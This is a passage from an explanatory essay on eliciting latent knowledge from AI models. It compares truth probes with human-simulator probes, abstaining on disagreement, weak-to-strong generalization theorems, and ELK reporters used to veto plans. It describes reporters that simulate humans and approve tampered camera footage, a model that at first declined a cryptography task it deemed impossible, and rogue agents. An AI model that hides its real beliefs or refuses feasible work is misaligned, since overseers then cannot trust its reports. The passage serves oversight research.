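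Cook notes that the search for the seeds' origin needed a lot of brute force. Until Claude had run it, no part of the model could have contained the fact that one seed came from a particular second in August 1997. But the claim that the seeds are hashes of English phrases was all over the web. A probe run on that claim before the search could well have found M and H both marking it true, in which case the policy would have raised no flag and returned the wrong answer.

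Burns had a related worry that a superhuman model might contain enough information to determine whether a statement is true without representing the answer, because representing it does not help the model predict the next word. Burns expected that a suitable prompt or a small change in training would fix this. For example, a prompt could list very hard questions with correct answers, so that the model predicts another correct answer. This might bring out information the model already contains, but it can't replace a search the model has not yet carried out.

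A model can also be confidently wrong at first. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model first declined to work on the problem because it considered further improvement impossible. After a researcher urged it to look for new ideas, it worked for three days, generated several hundred million tokens (words or parts of words), and found an attack 200 to 800 times better than the best known one. If its activations at the start matched what it wrote, M would have marked "this attack can be improved" false. An expert who knew the literature might have agreed, and again there would have been no flag. This is one case, and the model's first reply may have reflected reluctance more than belief.

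The flag rate on the same question can therefore change over time:

| When the probe reads the statement | M | H | Likely flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model has worked on it | A guess, often the same as human opinion | Expert belief | Often none |
| After the work, with the proof in the prompt | Confident | Old belief, or the belief of someone who accepts the proof | As in the tally, or none |
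| After publication and retraining | Confident | Confident | None |

In the middle row, H will agree with M if it tracks a human who has read and accepted the proof. But Moshkovitz found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help. An H that tracks what humans can follow unaided might have stayed near 50/50, and the flag would have kept firing even with the proof in the prompt.

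Models may still answer some questions correctly at a glance that no human can. Practice on thousands of hard problems could make a model's first guesses better than any expert's, much as experienced mathematicians often sense which conjectures are true long before anyone proves them. Researchers could test this with the 2026 results by running truth probes on the twelve statements in the tally, in an open-weight model whose training ended before October 2026, and checking whether any probe leaned toward the answers that experts did not expect.

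## Does abstaining throw away everything the model knows beyond humans?

In the tally of 2026 results, flags would have fired only on the questions where the AI gave experts an answer they did not already believe. This follows from how the policy works. Suppose the overseers can read M and H perfectly, and abstain on confidence gaps as well as contradictions. They then return an answer only if M and H share it, so every answer they return is one that an informed human would have given, and M can only block answers. In the invented frontier set, the policy returns 230 verdicts, 200 on settled questions and 30 on misconceptions that the model shares. It withholds all 520 answers that only the model had.

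Abstaining only on contradictions loses less. The overseers then have to decide what to do when M gives a verdict and H reads 0.5. If they return M's verdict, the policy returns 630 verdicts, including the model's 400 answers to open questions, and 600 of the 630 are right. Those 400 answers go beyond human knowledge, but the comparison with H does not check them. The invented set assumes that the model is never confidently wrong on an open question. If it were confidently wrong on 100 of the other 250 open questions, the overseers would return those errors without a flag, and accuracy would fall from 95% to 82%.

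On questions where H commits to a verdict, the choice of flag makes no difference, and the policy returns nothing but human verdicts.

### How many correct answers does each avoided error cost?

In the earlier example, M is right on 95% of yes/no questions and H on 70%. If their errors are independent, the policy answers 68% of the questions, and about 98% of those answers are right. Always returning M's verdict would answer every question with 95% accuracy. By abstaining, the overseers give up correct answers on 28.5% of the questions to avoid wrong ones on 3.5%, or about eight correct answers for each error avoided.

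| How the errors fall | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Correct model answers withheld | Wrong model answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H also gets wrong everything that M gets wrong | 75% | 93% | 25% | 0% |
| Errors coincide about as much as for probes on different models | 71% | 96% | 27% | 2% |
| Errors are independent | 68% | 98% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| M and H never err on the same question | 65% | 100% | 30% | 5% |

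In the top row, the unflagged answers are less accurate than M is on its own. Every flag there removes one of M's correct answers, so M's mistakes make up a larger share of what remains.

The unflagged answers are still far more accurate than H alone, even in the top row. Unflagged answers are more accurate than H alone whenever M is more accurate than H and H does better than a coin toss. In that case, M is right on more than half of the flagged questions, where the two contradict each other, so H is right on fewer than half. Since H is right on more than half of all questions, its accuracy on the unflagged ones must be higher than its overall accuracy.

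The trade-off gets worse as the model improves. With M at 99% and independent errors, the overseers withhold about 42 correct answers for each error they avoid. With M at 100%, they withhold correct answers on 30% of the questions and avoid no errors. The trade-off gets better as H improves. If AI-assisted study raises H to 85% while M stays at 95%, the overseers answer 81.5% of the questions with 99% accuracy, and withhold between three and four correct answers for each error they avoid. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

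### A theorem in which disagreement measures the gain

Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* supports the idea that a stronger model's advantage lies in its disagreements with a weaker one. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether it becomes more accurate than its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans who supervise a system more capable than themselves.

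Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the strong model must improve on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. They consider predictions of a number, such as a physical property of a molecule. Let $T$ be the function that gives the true value for each input, $W$ the weak model's predictions, and $S$ the strong model's predictions after training on $W$. Write $\|T-W\|^2$ for the average squared difference between $T$ and $W$ over all inputs. Then

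$$\|T-S\|^2 \;\le\; \|T-W\|^2 - \|S-W\|^2$$

The left side is the strong model's error. The right side is the weak model's error minus the *misfit*, which is Charikar and colleagues' term for the disagreement between the two models.

The theorem measures error by squared differences and makes three further assumptions. The functions the strong model can learn must form a *convex* set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed internal features. The set must also contain $T$, so the strong model must be able to represent the truth. Finally, $S$ must be the function in the set closest to $W$, which in practice requires plenty of data. The theorem assumes nothing about how good the weak model is.

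The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Expanding the weak model's error gives

$$\|T-W\|^2 = \|T-S\|^2 + \|S-W\|^2 + 2\langle T-S,\; S-W\rangle$$

where the last bracket is the average product of the two differences. The theorem follows if this bracket is not negative. To show this, take a small step from $S$ toward $T$, to the point $S + \lambda(T-S)$. This point is a weighted average of two functions in the set, so it is also in the set. It can't be closer to $W$ than $S$ is, because $S$ is the closest function there. Writing out the two distances gives

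$$\lambda^2\|T-S\|^2 + 2\lambda\langle T-S,\; S-W\rangle \;\ge\; 0$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and letting it shrink to zero leaves only the bracket, which therefore cannot be negative.

In a two-dimensional picture, the truth is at (0, 0), the weak model is at (3, 4), and the strong model can reach any point on the horizontal axis. Trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model ends up at (3, 0), the closest point to the weak model that it can reach. The weak model's squared error is 25 and the strong model's is 9, so the gain is 16, which equals the squared distance between the two models, their disagreement. The strong model has copied the part of the weak model's error that it can represent and dropped the rest. If the weak model had been at (5, 0), the strong model would have copied it exactly, with no disagreement and no gain.

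Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement in experiments on synthetic data, and was close to it on three sets of molecules. They also proved a version for limited data and a strong model that can only approximate the truth. This version adds error terms that shrink with more data and a better approximation, but they can be large. On one set of molecules, subtracting the disagreement from the weak model's error gave −0.89 for one teacher, even though a squared error can't be negative.

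### The extension to true/false questions

The policy studied here compares verdicts of true and false, which the original theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to models that output a probability. They measure error by *cross-entropy*, which penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to what turns out to be true. They measure disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

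$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where $p$ is the strong model's probability and $q$ the weak model's. The strong model's cross-entropy is then at most the weak model's minus the average divergence.

The strong model must still be able to represent the truth, and training must minimise this divergence with the strong model's output in the first position. Standard training puts the teacher's labels there. Convexity is also harder to satisfy, because an average of two ordinary linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted mixture of $k$ classifiers and keep their outputs from being too close to 0 or 1. This adds an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. They used 100 classifiers in their experiments.

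On four language datasets, every strong model had a lower loss than its teacher, and the strong models that disagreed more with their teachers gained more. However, the gain was smaller than the disagreement, mainly because the strong models could not represent the truth exactly. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured errors against the best strong model trained on correct labels instead of against the truth, the gain and the disagreement matched much better.

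The theorem does not guarantee an improvement in accuracy, so overseers who abstain on contradictions can still keep part of the gain in cross-entropy. If a statement is true and the strong model raises its probability from the teacher's 0.6 to 0.95, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.05. Both models classify the statement as true, so there is no contradiction to flag, and the overseers could pass on the higher probability.

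Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) later dropped the assumptions that the set is convex and that the strong model can represent the truth, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, but their inequality has an error term that may cancel the gain. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), both the strong model's earlier training data and the weak labels are biased, and ordinary training on weak labels does not in general converge to the truth.

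### Why M and H need not obey the theorem

M has no advantage over H on questions where they agree, so its entire advantage in accuracy comes from the questions where they disagree. This is true by definition. The theorem makes the stronger claim that the disagreements favor the strong model so consistently that the gain is at least as large as the disagreement.

For M and H, this stronger claim usually fails. The disagreement is $d = b + c$ and the accuracy gain is $b - c$, where $c$ is the share of questions that only H gets right, so

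$$\text{gain} = d - 2c$$

The gain equals the disagreement only if $c$ is zero, meaning that M is never wrong where H is right. If M is 95% accurate, H is 70% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of cases, but the gain is 25 percentage points. Abstaining prevents errors only in cases where M is wrong and H is right. If the theorem held for M and H, there would be no such cases, and they would be in the top row of the table above.

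The theorem works because the strong model learns from the weak one and, by construction, ends up as close to it as possible within a set that contains the truth. M is not related to H in this way, since both are features that a model acquired while learning to predict text. M may therefore differ from H in a direction that leads away from the truth.

Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles, training the less capable model on the more capable one's labels. The disagreement then measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a deliberate swap when they reduced the data used to build the models' internal features. The simpler model learned better features than the complex one, so the model assumed to be stronger was actually weaker. An overseer who sees only two candidates and how much they disagree cannot tell whether the disagreement reflects a gain or a loss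 in accuracy.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which each input has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The teacher predicts $2u+z+v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u+z$, and its average squared disagreement with the teacher is 1.

| The truth | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
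| $\tfrac{1}{2}u+v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u-v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |

The two rows have the same inputs, predictions and disagreement, and differ only in the truth. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not apply, because the truth depends on $v$, which the student can't use. Li and Cai prove that without correct labels, any method for deciding whether the student beats the teacher must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A few correct labels can settle which case holds, but overseers rarely have them for frontier questions.

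### What happened when strong models learned from weak ones

The experiments that started this line of research also show how much performance a strong model loses when it is made to agree with a weak one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) trained models of very different sizes from the GPT-4 family on language tasks, chess puzzles and predictions of which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers measured the *performance gap recovered*, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

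The students nearly always beat their teachers. The largest ones often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks, but only about 10% of it on chatbot preferences. The researchers also measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer, since a student that always agreed with its teacher would gain nothing. Under ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copies some of the teacher's mistakes.

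Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. The researchers also added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the recovered share of the gap on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had learned from.

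In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the language experiments with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they had initially differed more from their teacher. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy.

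Their averages also allow a rough test of the abstention policy. The weak teachers were right on 79.2% of questions, and the strong models were right on 86.3% when trained on correct labels. Goel and colleagues give 89.2% as the ceiling for combining the two. If that is the share of questions on which at least one model was right, then only the strong model was right on 10.0% and only the weak model on 2.9%. Abstaining whenever they disagreed would have left 87.1% of the questions answered, with 87.6% accuracy. That is barely better than the strong model alone, because the weak model was also wrong on nearly four fifths of the questions the strong model got wrong.

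In these experiments, the students trained on weak labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the strong model had got right, and 42.2% of those that only the weak model had got right. Overall, they answered about 65% of the disputed questions correctly, whereas abstaining would have left all of them unanswered. The experiments used pairs of language models, whose errors may overlap more or less than those of M and H.

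### Discarding labels is not the same as withholding answers

Some newer methods do discard disputed cases, but only during training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents based on Claude searched for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. Their best method for predicting chat preferences recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for existing methods that two researchers had spent seven days tuning.

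Another of the agents' methods recovered 93% and used something close to a disagreement flag. It trained CCS probes on the strong model's activations and compared the best probe's predictions with the weak teacher's labels. It gave almost no weight to examples where the two disagreed, since at least one had to be wrong, and weighted the other examples based on whichever of the two was more confident. The finished model still answered every question, including ones like those given almost no weight in training.

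The result comes from small models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and the agents could check their scores without limit. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on a much larger production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) filter a weak teacher's labels without comparing two sources. They train a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether each answer is correct, and keep only the answers the network rates highest. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on these answers did at least as well as students trained on correct labels in six of eight comparisons. On chess puzzles, the method mostly kept easier positions, yet the largest student solved 44.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 39.9% when trained on correct solutions and 6.9% for its teacher.

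Agreement between two weak teachers was a less reliable filter. In one model family, the largest student reached 85.1% accuracy on the general-knowledge questions with examples filtered this way, slightly below the 86.0% it reached with examples chosen at random. The filter helped in the other family. The small network worked better, but it needs labelled questions to learn from. It also became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

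A model can therefore learn from the cases where its sources agree and use what it has learned where they don't. The policy of keeping every candidate rules this out, because it applies the agreement test to each final answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) relies even less on agreement. When the strong model predicts that it can answer a question correctly, the method trains it on its own label and ignores the weak model's label.

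### What overseers still get

Abstaining removes the model's advantage over informed humans, but the human answers that remain can be valuable. H tracks what a person would believe after careful study, and in most cases nobody has done that study. Suppose reaching H's 70% accuracy takes an expert a month per question. If the candidates are read perfectly and their errors are independent, the policy answers 680 of 1,000 questions without any of that work, and 98% of those answers are right.

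Abstaining also does not hide the model's verdict. On a yes/no question where the human verdict is known, a contradiction flag means that M gives the opposite verdict. For example, someone who knew that experts believed the 3SUM hypothesis and saw a contradiction flag on it could infer that M labels it false. But the overseers lose their justification for relying on that answer, because the flag does not show whether M is right.

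With imperfect candidates, the flag may not reflect M's answer. With the noise assumed earlier, most contradiction flags in the routine set were false alarms, so inferring M's answer from one would usually be a mistake. In the frontier set, most contradiction flags were real.

People may still act on a flag. In the German screening study, radiologists changed their verdict after 48% of the alerts. If users treat every contradiction flag as the model's answer and follow it, they end up with M's verdict on every question, including all the errors that abstaining was meant to prevent.

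A flag reveals much less when humans are undecided. If H reads 0.5, the confidence-gap flag fires whether M reads 0.95 or 0.05. A user who sees only the flag learns that the model has an answer, but not which one. In the frontier set, 400 of the 520 flags are of this kind. Overseers who can see the readings also learn whether the confident candidate reads high or low. They can use Burns's test to guess that this candidate is M, though the test is fallible.

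Open-ended questions are harder still, because knowing that the human answer is wrong seldom reveals the right one. A contradiction flag on "the seeds are hashes of English phrases" would not have pointed anyone to drand48. Questions with numerical answers are an exception when humans firmly believe a particular value. Suppose H tracks a firm human belief that the matrix multiplication exponent is 2, and M tracks its true value, 9/4. Asking whether the exponent is below 2.2 raises a flag, because H marks the claim true and M marks it false. Asking whether it is below 2.3 raises no flag, because both mark it true. Overseers can keep halving the range from 2 to 2.371 in this way, and nine questions are enough to locate the exponent to within 0.001.

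This works because a belief about the number implies a belief about every such threshold. Humans have no such beliefs about the individual steps of an algorithm they have never seen, so H would read 0.5 on a question about any one step, and the flag would fire whatever M's answer was. People could therefore learn the number 9/4 from the flags, but not the algorithm or the proof, which they would need to check it.

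## When is abstaining better than choosing a candidate?

In the example with M at 95%, H at 70% and independent errors, abstaining gives up about eight correct answers for each error it avoids, if the overseers would otherwise return M's verdict. But they don't know which candidate is M, so if they didn't abstain, they would have to guess which one to use.

### How harmful must a wrong answer be?

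Let a right answer be worth +1, a wrong answer −L and silence 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the candidate the overseers would choose is M rather than H. As before, $d$ is the share of questions on which the two contradict each other, $b$ the share that only M gets right, and $c$ the share that only H gets right. On a flagged question, the chosen verdict is right with probability

$$r = \frac{pb + (1-p)c}{d}$$

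On average, returning it is worth $r - (1-r)L$. Abstaining is better when this is negative, which happens when

$$L > \frac{r}{1-r}$$

In the example, $b$ is 28.5%, $c$ is 3.5% and $d$ is 32%, so M is right on 89% of the flagged questions. If the overseers are 80% sure which candidate is M, $r$ is 0.73 and the threshold is about 2.8. If they are certain, the threshold is about 8.1. So if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, abstaining is better even when they know which candidate is M, because M is wrong on 11% of the flagged questions.

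The table gives the threshold for the four ways in which the errors of M and H might fall.

| How the errors fall | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.8 | $p$ = 0.9 | $p$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H also gets wrong everything that M gets wrong | 1 | 4 | 9 | None: always choose M |
| Errors coincide about as much as for probes on different models | 1 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 13 |
| Errors are independent | 1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
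| M and H never err on the same question | 1 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6 |

Doubt about which candidate is M matters more than how the errors are distributed. When $p$ is at least 0.5, the threshold can't exceed $p/(1-p)$, however good the model is. If M's accuracy rises from 95% to 99% and errors are independent, the threshold rises from 8 to 42 for overseers who know which candidate is M, but only from 2.8 to 3.7 for overseers who are 80% sure. Better models therefore do little to strengthen the case for choosing unless methods of identifying M also improve.

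Since trusted labels tend to favor H, the probability could be below one half. At $p$ = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.5, so abstaining is better even if a wrong answer does slightly less harm than a right one does good.

### One mistake, repeated on every flag

The average hides how the errors would arrive. Overseers would probably choose a candidate once and then use it for every flagged question. In a set of 1,000 questions there are 320 flags, and with L = 2 the possible results are:

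| Policy on flagged questions | Right | Wrong | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return M's verdict | 285 | 35 | +215 |
| Return H's verdict | 35 | 285 | −535 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the overseers are 80% sure, choosing is worth +65 on average, which seems better than abstaining, but a single choice makes the total either 215 or −535. There is a one in five chance of the loss, in which 89% of the flagged answers are wrong together. If the overseers instead identified M separately for each question, with an independent 80% chance of success each time, the average would still be +65 and the total would rarely be more than about 40 points away from it.

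Many wrong answers at once can do more harm than the same number scattered over time. Researchers may combine several of them in one argument, and an institution that could absorb a few errors may not survive hundreds. Suppose the overseers give a net loss over the whole set $k$ times the weight of an equal gain. As long as M would produce a net gain and H a net loss, abstaining is better when

$$L > \frac{pb + k(1-p)c}{pc + k(1-p)b}$$

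At $p$ = 0.8, the threshold falls from 2.8 to 1.7 if losses count double, and to 1 if they count four times. Counting losses double has the same effect as lowering the overseers' confidence that they have found M from 80% to 67%, and counting them four times has the same effect as lowering it to 50%.

If they identified M afresh for each question, the same aversion would make almost no difference at L = 2, because the whole set would hardly ever end in a net loss. Choosing is so risky because a wrong choice is repeated across the whole set. But a repeated mistake is also easier to discover, since checking a few flagged answers would soon expose a candidate that is wrong on nine in ten.

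Knowing which candidate is M does not remove this kind of risk entirely. M's own errors may also cluster, for example if the model has accepted one false result and derived many others from it.

### Silence is not always neutral

Giving abstention a value of 0 assumes that waiting does no harm. If a decision has to be made today, abstaining may do some harm, $S$, and the threshold becomes $(r+S)/(1-r)$. If abstaining does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold rises from 2.8 to 6.5 for overseers who are 80% sure, and from 8.1 to 17 for overseers who are certain.

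Abstaining is worth 0 only if people learn about the contradiction flag and hold off acting on the human view. If the overseers say nothing and everyone keeps acting on that view, the result is the same as choosing H, and a mistaken belief can persist. For example, a computer scientist who never heard about a flag on the 3SUM hypothesis would have kept treating it as true, when they might otherwise have started looking for a faster algorithm.

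H has no verdict on open questions, so choosing H by mistake has the same result as abstaining. With only two candidates, the threshold therefore depends only on M's accuracy on open questions, not on $p$. In the version of the frontier set where the model answers 500 open questions and gets 100 of them wrong, returning M's verdicts is better than abstaining if L is below 4. Adding the misaligned-AI candidate that Burns allowed for would make choosing the wrong candidate a risk again.

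### Vetoing a plan

The value of L depends on what the overseers use the answers for. In the vault example, they ask whether the diamond would still be there after a proposed plan. They need the answer only to avoid carrying out a bad plan, and if there is any doubt, they can carry out a different plan instead.

Christiano and colleagues recommend a policy of this kind as a stopgap for anyone who has to handle a powerful AI with little preparation. They would train a variety of reporters and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely learned to simulate a human, so an alarming answer that no human would have given should be believed even if all the other reporters disagree. They add that this argument does not hold if training has rewarded any of the reporters for being alarming, or for being different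 for its own sake. That is a reason to be cautious about giving a veto to candidates produced by methods like *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which trains classifiers to differ.

A veto makes sense when the stakes are very high. If losing the diamond is 1,000 times as bad as finding a good plan is good, a plan is worth carrying out only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be safe. A verdict that is right 89% of the time is far too unreliable for that, even if the overseers know it comes from M.

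A veto loses the value of the plans it rejects, which may be small even if there are many false alarms. Suppose the system has found 1,000 safe plans whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each candidate wrongly rejects 5% of them at random.

| Candidates with a veto | Safe plans that pass | Average value of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 663 | 0.998 |
| 16 | 440 | 0.998 |
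| 100 | 6 | about 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 0 | No plan left |

With eight candidates, false alarms rule out a third of the safe plans, but the overseers lose almost none of the value. If the plans were instead 1,000 separate questions, the overseers would lose a third of the answers. False alarms become a serious problem only when there are a hundred or more candidates.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are unrelated to how good a plan is. If the best plans are ones humans can't follow, a confidence-gap flag would be a poor basis for a veto. An informed human who sees a normal video after a long series of baffling actions might think there is a 50% chance that the diamond is safe. The flag would fire whenever M was confident, and the overseers would reject every such plan, including those M correctly classified as safe. A better rule is to reject a plan only if some candidate classifies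 it as unsafe. If H is 0.5, the plan goes ahead when M is 0.95 and is rejected when M is 0.05.

Missed tampering is much more dangerous than a false alarm. Suppose 50 of the plans under consideration involve tampering that no human would notice, and M detects 49. On a list of 50 questions, that would be one error. But the system in the vault carries out whichever plan leads to the best-looking video, and a tampered camera can show a perfect one, so the search may well select the one plan that M missed.

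### What one honest reporter is worth

All this assumes that M is among the candidates. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals for getting honest answers from a model, including some that trained many reporters and selected those that agreed with the rest. The center objected that this helps only if the set already contains direct translators, and that getting even one into the set would provide most of the value. If training favors human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favor them further.

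How overseers handle disagreement matters when, for example, a set of reporters contains nine human simulators and one direct translator. Selecting for agreement removes the translator, whereas giving every reporter a veto lets the translator stop a plan on its own. This makes even one translator very useful in screening.

A flag is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, because the overseers would still have to decide which of the ten reporters to believe. If the other nine all share H's verdicts, a reporter picked at random is right on only 19% of the flagged questions in the running example. Picking at random is then better than abstaining only if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

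Training a large set of reporters also does not guarantee that the set contains a direct translator. One proposal was to give each reporter a different random part of the model's activations, in the hope that some parts would be enough to translate from but not enough to simulate a human. The Alignment Research Center replied that simulating a human may require far fewer activations than translating does. In that case, almost any part that allows translation also allows simulation, and every reporter could be a simulator. They would then all report that a tampered camera was fine, so none would trigger a veto.

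### Could overseers do without the superhuman answers?

If screening is enough for safety, overseers could leave conjectures unanswered and lose only the benefits of knowing the answers. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that a limited set of answers would be enough. They call this aim *narrow elicitation*, which means getting honest answers to questions people already understand, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. Narrow questions include whether a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake, but not whether an alien form of life has moral value.

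They illustrate the boundary with Bob, a person whose brain contains tiny machines. If someone asks Bob for a random number and the machines make him say "7", a narrow answer need not mention them, because people expect no explanation beyond chance. If someone asks him for the capital of France and a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would recall "Paris", saying that he answered because he learned it at school would be plainly false.

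Narrow answers are enough, the argument goes, because people don't have to settle every difficult question now. If AI keeps them safe and free to learn, they can leave those questions to their wiser future selves. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone comparing possible versions of themselves tomorrow, one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and choosing which should make the next decision. The chosen version then picks a successor in the same way, and so on. Each choice requires only answers about ordinary facts, so nobody in the chain has to judge the distant future directly.

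Humans cannot always answer a question they understand, as the example of subtle tampering in the vault shows. Narrow elicitation therefore still depends on information that only the model has. It is compatible with abstaining because the overseers can reject a plan without learning how the tampering works.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a danger that narrow answers would not reveal. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world shows someone a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, that person decides to spend their life making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong to a human at any point, so M and H would both give reassuring answers to narrow questions about whether the person is safe and healthy, and no flag would be raised.

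They tentatively suggest fixing this by comparing many versions of the person, each of whom saw different but equally acceptable advertisements. If nearly all of these versions think the paperclip plan is a bad idea, the one who likes it probably should not decide. This requires the AI to reliably say what would have happened in other circumstances, and they are unsure whether it could. If it can't, the case for making do with narrow answers is much weaker.

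### Competitors who do not abstain

Even if overseers could safely do without superhuman answers, other developers might not want to. Christiano and colleagues therefore require a solution to be *competitive*, meaning that it adds little to the computation needed for training, runs about as fast as the original system, and does the original task about as well. If plans that nobody understands are very effective, there may be strong incentives to use them despite the risk, and a safe method that performs much worse would not remove those incentives.

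Screening could come close to meeting this requirement. The system would still use everything it knows when planning, and the overseers would lose only the plans they reject. Abstaining on questions that people want answered is much harder to reconcile with the requirement, because a competitor could return the answers that the system withholds.

Burns saw the same difficulty with training a model on human judgements of what is true. If the model makes only claims that people can assess, it may be uncompetitive, and if it also makes claims they can't assess, some may be false without anyone noticing. Abstaining avoids those unnoticed false claims, but may leave the model uncompetitive. Burns proposed identifying the model's own belief and using it, which is better than abstaining only if the overseers can choose between the candidates well enough to meet the thresholds above.

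OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026 and signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

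This is an argument for giving up some superhuman ability, but it does not straightforwardly support abstaining. A limit on capability prevents the model from acquiring the knowledge, while abstaining only stops people from receiving it as an answer. If the model also acts in the world, it can still use that knowledge, so the overseers would have many of the drawbacks of a limit without all of its protection.

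The main argument on the other side is defense against other AI. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks this is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Pachocki expects to need them to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures, though he also rejects racing ahead at all costs.

Abstaining works better for some of these tasks than for others. Stopping a rogue agent is mostly screening, so a defender can block a program if any candidate classifies it as hostile, and accept that this sometimes blocks a harmless one. Inventing a new defense requires ideas that people don't have, and a confidence-gap flag withholds those ideas. Abstaining also leaves the system vulnerable while its defenders wait.

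An agreement between developers would weaken the competitive argument, because no company would lose customers by being more careful than the rest. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI to an agreed level. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures for Anthropic but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss, which does not reflect the later training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

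Compliance with a shared rule about abstaining would be even harder to measure. Outsiders could not judge it from a company's flag rate, because that rate depends on which questions people ask, how many candidates the company keeps and how wide a neutral band it uses. A company that wanted to answer more questions could discard candidates, possibly including M, until the flags stopped.

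## Can a flagged question be settled another way?

When disagreement flags a question, the overseers lose the whole answer only if they have no other way to settle the question. For many questions, they can ask the model for evidence that people can test without trusting the model, such as a proof, a program or a design to try in a laboratory. How much of the loss they recover depends on how much each kind of check costs and how long it takes.

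### Proofs that a computer can check

The easiest first step is to look for an existing answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which experts reviewed AI answers to 700 mathematical conjectures that a database listed as open. They classified 13 as addressed, and eight of those already had a solution in the literature.

If there is no published answer, the overseers can ask for a proof in Lean. A person confirms that the definitions and the theorem mean what they should, and Lean checks the rest. *EconCSLib* (2026) notes that the proof can run to hundreds of thousands of lines and calls the cost of using AI to write such proofs "non-trivial but manageable".

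*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) gives figures for one new theorem about charged gas in equilibrium. An AI model wrote an ordinary proof, and other AI tools translated it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Ilin wrote no code but spent about 50 hours over ten days supervising the work. The tools cost $200 by subscription and would have cost about $6,300 at list prices.

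Finding a proof in the first place is more expensive. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems attempted 68 open problems with a budget of $300 each, and only formally verified solutions counted. The success rate was about 3%, so each solution cost roughly $10,000. After the other 97% of attempts, an overseer would still not know the answer to the flagged question.

Delays also vary. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Lean certificates for all ten open problems in its August 2026 announcement, so outsiders did not have to wait for the answers to be checked. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a commercial prover failed to formalize either of two recent papers after tens of hours, though *LeanMarathon*'s own system completed both.

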